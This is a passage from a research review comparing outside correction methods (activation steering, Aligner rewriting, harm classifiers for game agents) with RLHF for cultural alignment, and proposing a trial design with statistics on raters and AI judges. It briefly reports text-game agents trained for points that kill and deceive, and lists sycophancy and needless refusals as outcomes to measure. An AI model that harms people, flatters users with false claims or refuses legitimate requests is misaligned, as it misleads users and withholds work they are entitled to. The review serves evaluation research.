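When the model is given a new dilemma, the system adds α·v to the activations in four of its layers. Suppose one number in the list is 0.6 higher for the secular choice in one dilemma and 0.2 higher in another. Its average difference is 0.4, so with α = 0.35 the system adds 0.14 to it. A negative α pushes the model towards traditional values.

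The direction is the same for every country, but the researchers chose α separately for each one, picking the value that brought the model closest to the country's real position on a set of training dilemmas. Their most effective version also used a detailed prompt describing a typical resident. The table gives the model's distance on the map from two of the four countries tested.

| Model and country | Default | Detailed prompt | Prompt and steering |
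|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Denmark | 2.08 | 2.03 | 0.48 |
| Gemma, Denmark | 2.14 | 1.19 | 1.63 |
| Llama, Denmark | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| Qwen, India | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Gemma, India | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Llama, India | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.86 |

Steering closed most of the gap to India for Qwen and Gemma but only about a quarter of it for Llama. For Gemma and Denmark, the prompt did better without steering.

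The experiment shows that the researchers could move a model to a chosen point, but it doesn't show that the model understands a country's culture. The detailed prompt gives the country's average answers to the same ten survey questions that the dilemmas came from, and the researchers tuned α to reach the country's position. The prompts can also give the model wrong information. They describe a typical Dane as "Not very happy" and a typical Mexican as "Not at all happy", which looks like an error, since people in both countries usually report being happy in surveys.

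Dang and colleagues checked the dilemmas by giving them to 65 people in Vietnam, along with the original survey questions. People's survey answers correlated significantly with their choices in the dilemmas for six of the ten topics. But the correlation for one of the six, trust in other people, was negative (−0.30), so those dilemmas may measure trust backwards.

Steering had two measured side effects. The first was that for each unit a model moved in the intended direction, it also moved between 0.72 and 0.81 units along the other scale. The two scales are also correlated among real countries, so some of this movement may reflect how values go together. It would still make it hard to match a model to a country that is secular but puts security ahead of self-expression.

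The second was a loss of system-level capability. On 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, Gemma's accuracy fell from 60.8 to 53.6 percent with the prompt and steering. The detailed prompt alone lowered it to 56.2 percent, so steering didn't cause the whole loss. Qwen's accuracy fell by 3.4 points, and that of Llama, which had moved least on the map, fell by 1.0. Gemma's loss is comparable to some alignment taxes in models whose weights did change, although Dang and colleagues call the trade-off mild. The loss should disappear when the operator removes the prompt and switches off the steering, which is an advantage over the forgetting that retraining can cause.

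### An outside conscience for a game-playing agent

Results from text adventure games suggest that an outside correction can also cost more than training. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, took agents trained to win points and added classifiers that estimate whether an action involves killing, deception or other harm. The system combines the two sets of probabilities:

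π(action) = (1 − α) · P_agent(action) + α · P_classifier(action)

If the agent would attack a guard 80 percent of the time and the classifier gives that action a probability of 10 percent, the combined probability at α = 0.5 is 45 percent. The researchers compared this with an earlier agent trained with an "artificial conscience", a penalty for harmful actions. The table scales violations so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

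| Agent | Game points | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Outside classifiers, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Outside classifiers, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |

The outside method had slightly fewer violations overall but lost about half the points, while training with a conscience kept 93 percent of them. The outside method did better when aimed at one specific fault. At α = 1, it cut killing to 50, compared with 102 for the agent trained with a conscience.

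Classifier errors probably explain some of the lost points. On average, the classifiers were right 88.8 percent of the time and caught 89.6 percent of harmful actions. But harmful actions can be rare. For example, only about 100 of some 20,000 choices involved killing. At those rates, a classifier would correctly flag about 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag more than 2,000 harmless choices.

### What was set against RLHF, and what it cost

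Only Ji and colleagues compared their design directly with RLHF on the same base model. Dang and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and trained no alternative for comparison. Mujtaba and colleagues compared theirs with a trained system, but that system's reward came from game points and a classifier, not from people's choices between answers.

The country table in *Modular Pluralism* allows a rougher comparison, since Llama 2 13B Chat is the same base model after SFT and RLHF. The base model with community models was closer to national opinion, with an average distance of 0.274 against 0.322 for the Chat model alone. On the American groups, the Chat model alone did better, with 44.8 percent accuracy against 40.5 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF because the Chat model had also been through SFT.

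Training an outside component can take far fewer resources than training the main model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Ji and colleagues estimate that RLHF needs 22.5 times the resources of training a 7-billion-parameter Aligner. However, Aligner also has to run on every answer. It takes about as long to run as a Llama 2 model of its own size, so the 7-billion-parameter version roughly doubles the computation for a 7-billion-parameter main model and adds about a tenth for one with 70 billion. The user also has to wait for the main model to finish its answer before the rewriting starts. *Stream Aligner* (2025) describes a later version that corrects one sentence at a time.

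*Modular Pluralism* calculates its extra computation as 10.4 percent by dividing the 42 billion parameters of its six community models by the 405 billion of a larger main model. The same calculation gives 323 percent for Llama 2 13B, the main model in the country table. The calculation also leaves out the main model's own extra work. In distributional mode, the main model, which is the most computationally demanding part of the system, answers the question once for each comment, so six communities require six runs.

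Steering takes almost no extra computation, since it only adds a stored list of numbers to the model's activations in four layers. But the operator needs access to those activations, which companies don't normally give to customers of their closed models. Aligner needs only the text of an answer, so it can be used with closed models too.

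## What a fair comparison would require

Neither Ji and colleagues nor Chang tested whether an oversight branch preserves more ability than RLHF and serves different cultures better. One trial could test both claims by comparing several versions of one open model, with raters from the countries concerned. Measuring the results would be harder than training the models, because both questionnaires and AI judges can give misleading results about culture.

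### The versions to compare

The trial should start from an open model that has been through SFT but no preference tuning, such as the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 32B. Researchers would make one version with RLHF, one with an oversight branch, one with both, and one with neither. Two more versions would test possible improvements to RLHF, and a control would test whether the branch does anything that context and extra computation can't.

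| Version | Training after SFT | Added when the model is used |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | None | Nothing |
| RLHF | Standard RLHF | Nothing |
| Branch | None | Oversight branch |
| RLHF and branch | Standard RLHF | Oversight branch |
| Varied RLHF | RLHF with more varied raters and candidate answers | Nothing |
| Group RLHF | The same varied data, with a reward model for each group | Nothing |
| Context control | None | The cultural setting, and as much computation as the branch uses |

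A debate between Dike and Eris can take 30 model calls for one text, so a fair comparison needs a control that uses the same amount of computation. In this control, the SFT model gets the same description of the user's setting, then drafts, criticises and revises its own answer. This is a strong baseline, since self-correction raised GPT-4's helpfulness more than Aligner did. The control needs no training, so researchers can run it on the RLHF model too.

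The overseers should be copies of the same SFT model. If GPT-4 were the overseer, the branch version would get help from a stronger model that had already been trained with RLHF.

Each method also needs to be well tuned, and the RLHF models that Aligner beat may not have been. Supporters of each method could choose its settings on practice prompts, with equal budgets, before anyone sees the test prompts. Researchers should also train each RLHF version several times with different random seeds. In the comparison of two constitutions, each version was trained only once, which makes chance hard to rule out.

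### What each comparison would test

| Claim | Versions to compare |
|---|---|
| RLHF causes the faults in this model | RLHF and SFT only |
| A branch can replace RLHF | Branch and RLHF |
| A branch improves a model trained with RLHF | RLHF and branch, against RLHF |
| A branch adds something beyond context and computation | Branch and context control |
| More varied feedback reduces the faults | Varied RLHF and RLHF |
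| Pooling everyone's feedback is part of the problem | Group RLHF and varied RLHF |

The first four versions can also show whether the branch repairs damage from RLHF or corrects a fault that predates it. Suppose cultural skew is 2 points after SFT and 6 after RLHF. If the branch lowers these figures to 1 and 2, it removes one point from the SFT model and four from the RLHF model, so most of its effect is on the skew that RLHF added. If it removed one point from each, the 4 points that RLHF added would remain. The second result is quite possible, since Ryan and colleagues found that SFT often had a larger effect than preference tuning.

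### What to measure

A fair comparison would need to score skew and narrow range separately. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, when they had 12 models answer World Values Survey questions. They measured skew as the gap between the model's average answer and a country's, as a share of the scale, and range as the variance of the answers divided by the largest variance the scale allows.

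Suppose half of a population chooses 1 on a four-point scale and half chooses 4. The average is 2.5 and the normalised variance is 1. A model that splits its answers evenly between 2 and 3 has the same average, so its skew is zero, but its normalised variance is only 0.11.

Making a model's answers more random widens their range but can also shift their average. If a model gives four options, numbered 1 to 4, probabilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, its average answer is 3.0. Doubling the temperature makes the probabilities more even and lowers the average to about 2.8. Abels and colleagues avoid this by reweighting the options so that the spread grows but the average stays fixed. A branch that widened the range without such a correction might only be adding noise.

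A model's answers can also be close to one country's average by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries were close together, near the middle of the scale. Such a model matches countries with moderate averages well, even though it doesn't distinguish them from others. The trial should therefore also check whether a model's answers for, say, Jordan and Sweden differ as much as the two countries' real averages do.

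Testing for unresponsiveness to context requires pairs of prompts that differ only in the stated setting. The setting should change the answer in some pairs, such as those about tipping in Tokyo and elsewhere, but not in others, such as those about the boiling point of water at sea level. Researchers should report the success rate for each kind of pair separately, because otherwise a model that changed every answer at the mention of a country would look responsive.

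The remaining outcomes concern the whole system:

- **Capability:** System-level scores for reading, mathematics, programming and translation, compared with both the SFT checkpoint and the pretrained model.
- **Sycophancy:** How often the system endorses a user's false claim, including after several rounds of pressure.
- **Harm and needless refusals:** Harmful answers to dangerous requests, and refusals of legitimate ones, such as a historian's question about a dictator's speech.
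- **Cost and delay:** Computation and human moderators' time per answer, plus the typical wait and the wait for the slowest 5 percent. An average alone would hide long debates over a few disputed texts.

If harmful answers are rare, agreement between judges will look better than it is. Two judges who each picked 95 percent of answers at random and labelled them safe would still agree about 90 percent of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found such inflated agreement among AI judges, so the trial should report agreement after correcting for chance.

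### Comparing versions at equal helpfulness

A branch that blocks every answer is harmless but useless, so researchers need to test each method at several strengths and plot a trade-off curve like the one Lin and colleagues used for forgetting. They can vary the KL penalty or the length of training for RLHF, and the range of text that the branch permits.

Suppose that, at their default settings, the branch version gives harmful answers to 4 percent of dangerous requests and the RLHF version to 6 percent. If the branch version is also less helpful, its lower rate doesn't show that its method is safer, because an RLHF model made cautious enough to match its helpfulness might give harmful answers to only 3 percent.

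The SFT model with a branch may never become as helpful as the RLHF model, which would be strong evidence against using the branch as a replacement for RLHF. Researchers could still compare harm and cultural fit at the highest level of helpfulness that both models reach.

### When the questionnaire creates the result

Surveys are an easy way to measure skew and range, but a model's answers can depend on the layout of the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Every model's answers changed significantly when the researchers reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the changes often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.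 Someone running a trial could therefore mistake an effect of question layout for a cultural difference.

The results of an indirect test were also unstable. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated 600 pairs of these letters. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach also significantly changed preferences on a different set of three dimensions.

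Measuring a few values reveals little about the others. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by all six dimensions and then tried to recover the groups from fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. This was true of both people's and models' answers, so the questionnaire is part of the problem. If the trial measured only attitudes to authority, for instance, we couldn't assume that the result also applied to family life.

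Prompting models to answer as people from a particular country didn't solve the problem. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Part of that gap probably arises because a country's average can be 2.4, while a model has to choose 2 or 3. An automatically optimised prompt with example answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. This improvement suggests that a careless prompt could make the context control much weaker than it needs to be, and the branch would then win too easily.

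A study's main finding can depend on which answers the model is allowed to give. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also got unequal values when they forced the model to express a preference, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries. GPT-4o may still have a preference, since its training may have taught it to avoid such choices. A trial that used only one of these formats could therefore reach a misleading conclusion.

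Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to overturn their own results. For the trial, this would mean specifying the questions and formats beforehand, then inviting outsiders to look for a reasonable rewording that reverses the outcome.

### Stable rankings on shifting scores

In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) accept that cultural scores vary and test whether the ranking of models at least stays the same. They wrote 224 scenarios, each with two legitimate courses of action. One set contrasts sacred with secular values, and the other contrasts obedience with "emancipative" values such as autonomy and equality. A model's score is the share of its choices that favor the secular or emancipative side.

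The design covers every combination of seven themes, four roles and eight specific values, so researchers can separate the effect of the role from that of the subject. The model's role is to advise someone, act as an agent, choose on a person's behalf or judge another person's behaviour.

Across 20 models, the average score was 0.573 when the model acted as an agent and 0.797 when it judged someone else, a difference of more than a fifth of the scale. The models' rankings changed less between roles. Agreement among the rankings from the four roles was 0.740 for emancipative values and 0.510 for secular ones, where 1 means identical rankings and 0.25 is expected by chance. The highest- and lowest-ranked models mostly kept their places, but some in the middle moved by 9 to 14 positions.

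This supports comparing the trial's versions under identical conditions instead of interpreting one version's score alone. Even then, their ranking might be unreliable, because the versions would all descend from one model and might have similar scores, like the models in the middle of the table, whose order was least reliable. Sensitivity to the role also varied more than sixfold between models on the emancipative scale, so a version could improve the answers in one role and not in another.

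The trial should ask each question with the answer options in both orders, which *GYROval* did not do in its main test. In the items where a word-based check could identify the secular or emancipative option, that option came second 91.5 percent of the time, so a model that tended to choose second options would look more secular and emancipative than it was. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but the records omit the pilot's size and the models it used. Using both orders would double the number of questions asked and remove most of the doubt about order effects.

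Didenko and colleagues also used only one prompt template and did not give the scenarios to people. Their scores can rank models but can't show how closely any model's answers match those of Jordanians or Nigerians. The trial could keep the crossed design, add several prompt wordings, and give the same scenarios to people in each country.

Even a questionnaire that gives stable results may be a poor guide to what a model writes for users. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, a study of open models in which questionnaire answers and free-text answers had a median rank correlation of only 0.04. The main test of cultural fit should therefore have people judge a model's answers to ordinary requests, with surveys as supporting evidence.

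### Why the raters must come from the populations concerned

AI judges could assess those answers cheaply. Researchers usually validate such a judge by checking whether it agrees with people, but the result depends on which people they ask.

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) had five American and five mainland Chinese raters evaluate 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture. Ratings were consistent within each group, but the correlation between the groups' ratings was −0.12. The groups recognised the same things in the pictures but evaluated them differently. If American raters gave a convenience-store meal 2 out of 5 and Chinese raters gave it 4, a judge trained on the average would learn to give it 3, which suits neither group.

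Six AI judges rarely gave low ratings. On Chinese images, their average error was 1.83 points against the American ratings and 0.94 against the Chinese ones. Prompts with an American persona moved the judges towards the American ratings, but five of the six stayed closer to the Chinese ratings on these images. This matters for the trial because it shows that instructing a judge to take a population's point of view doesn't reliably make it do so. The direction of the bias depends on the test. Lee and colleagues chose many images that would divide the groups, and the Chinese raters usually gave higher ratings, so a judge that rarely gives low ratings ends up closer to them. A judge of text might favour Americans instead.

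A study of five African communities is closer to what the trial would need. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 community members to score 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. They found errors that an outsider could easily miss. For example, one story for AmaXhosa readers described *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as a food.

Five AI judges then scored the same stories. Their scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.89 with those of Luo raters, but only 0.26 to 0.40 with those of AmaXhosa raters. The lower correlations are imprecise because each community had only about 40 stories. Raters from Mozambique's Xichangana community gave their stories an average of 24.5 out of 100, and the judges scored them 35 to 45 points higher, a larger failure that is harder to attribute to chance. A trial that relied on these judges could report success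 in a community whose members thought the answers were bad.

*JuICE* (2026) looked at which errors AI judges miss. Forty-four native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 answers. No AI judge found more than 48 percent of the errors they marked. One person working alone would also miss some, so 100 percent isn't the right standard. The judges were best at catching errors in grammar and checkable facts, and worst at noticing missing cultural context.

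One example from *JuICE* shows why facts are not enough. A story set in Indonesia presents the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell. The description is grammatical, but Indonesians associate the scent with funerals and ceremonies. Giving one judge definitions and examples of such errors raised its F1, a score that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, only from 0.431 to 0.441.

AI judges do better on narrower questions. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two AI judges decided whether answers followed a documented norm, and each matched the majority of three annotators on 18 of 20 shared answers. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, average AI and human scores correlated at 0.78, and agreement was no weaker for languages with little training data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026)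 advises researchers to distinguish linguistic competence from cultural competence. The trial could use AI judges for linguistic competence, after checking them against local speakers, and human judges for cultural competence.

Whom the researchers hire within a country also matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that three AI judges agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Recruiting only students or English speakers would leave out much of a population. Ideally, Jordanians of different ages, regions and levels of education would compare answers in Arabic without knowing which version produced them. They would choose the answer they would rather receive and separately mark anything wrong for the setting. Fact-checkers would assess accuracy, because using approval alone would reward the flattery the trial was meant to detect.

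### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose Jordanian raters compare answers from the branch version with answers from the context control. If the two are equally good, the branch should win half the time. A win rate of 55 percent would be a modest but useful advantage. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, researchers need about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 784

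independent comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm, the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection, and the 0.05 in the denominator is the gap between 55 and 50 percent.

Comparisons by the same person aren't independent, because someone who likes short answers will keep choosing them. Didenko and colleagues give the standard correction, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If each rater makes m comparisons and the correlation between them is ρ, the sample must grow by a factor of

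1 + ρ(m − 1)

With 20 comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The trial then needs about 1,530 comparisons from 77 raters in each culture. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption that a pilot study should check. If it were 0.10, the number of comparisons would rise to about 2,270.

Adding raters helps more than lengthening their sessions. At a correlation of 0.05, the trial would need about 40 raters in each culture even if each person made unlimited comparisons. The same reasoning applies to prompts, since raters may favour the same version whenever they judge the same request. *GYROval* collected between 6,338 and 11,200 responses per model, but the repeated answers were so similar that the typical model's responses were worth only about 227 independent ones.

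Four main comparisons in six cultures would take about 36,700 judgements, which would cost at least $37,000 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human preference. A strict correction for testing four claims at once would raise the number of judgements for each comparison in each culture from 1,530 to about 2,170. The study would be substantial, but Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains more than six times as many comparisons as the design needs without that correction. Chang's 24 letters were too few to detect an advantage of this size.

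Capability needs its own calculation, because failing to find a loss doesn't prove that there is none. Suppose researchers want to rule out a loss of more than one percentage point. If adding the branch changes whether the answer is correct on 6 percent of questions, with gains and losses in balance, they need about

7.84 × 0.06 / 0.01² ≈ 4,700

questions, where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A few hundred questions could easily miss a loss that mattered.

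### Results for and against the branch

Researchers should publish their criteria before they collect the data. The branch would pass as a replacement for RLHF if, at equal helpfulness, it retained more capability and improved cultural fit without producing more harmful answers or needless refusals. As an addition to RLHF, it would have to clearly outperform RLHF alone and lose no more than one point of capability. In either case, "improved cultural fit" should mean that local raters prefer its answers in most of the cultures and that no culture is worse off. If the claim is that the branch adapts to every culture, better results for Jordanians would not make up for worse results for Nigerians.

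The context control could produce the most damaging result. If the branch won 50 percent of comparisons against the control, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, the trial would rule out a 55 percent win rate. Any improvement over the plain SFT model would then probably come from the stated setting or the extra computation, and a developer could get that improvement without a separate branch.

A drop in skew should also count against the branch if it occurred only because answers moved to the middle of the scale, as should a drop in harm that occurred only because refusals rose. If varied RLHF improved cultural fit as much as the branch did and cost less to run, the remaining case for the branch would depend on how much capability it preserved.

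The trial would also be inconclusive if standard RLHF caused no measurable skew or forgetting in the chosen model, because the branch would have nothing to repair. Researchers would then have to repeat the test on a model that had those faults.
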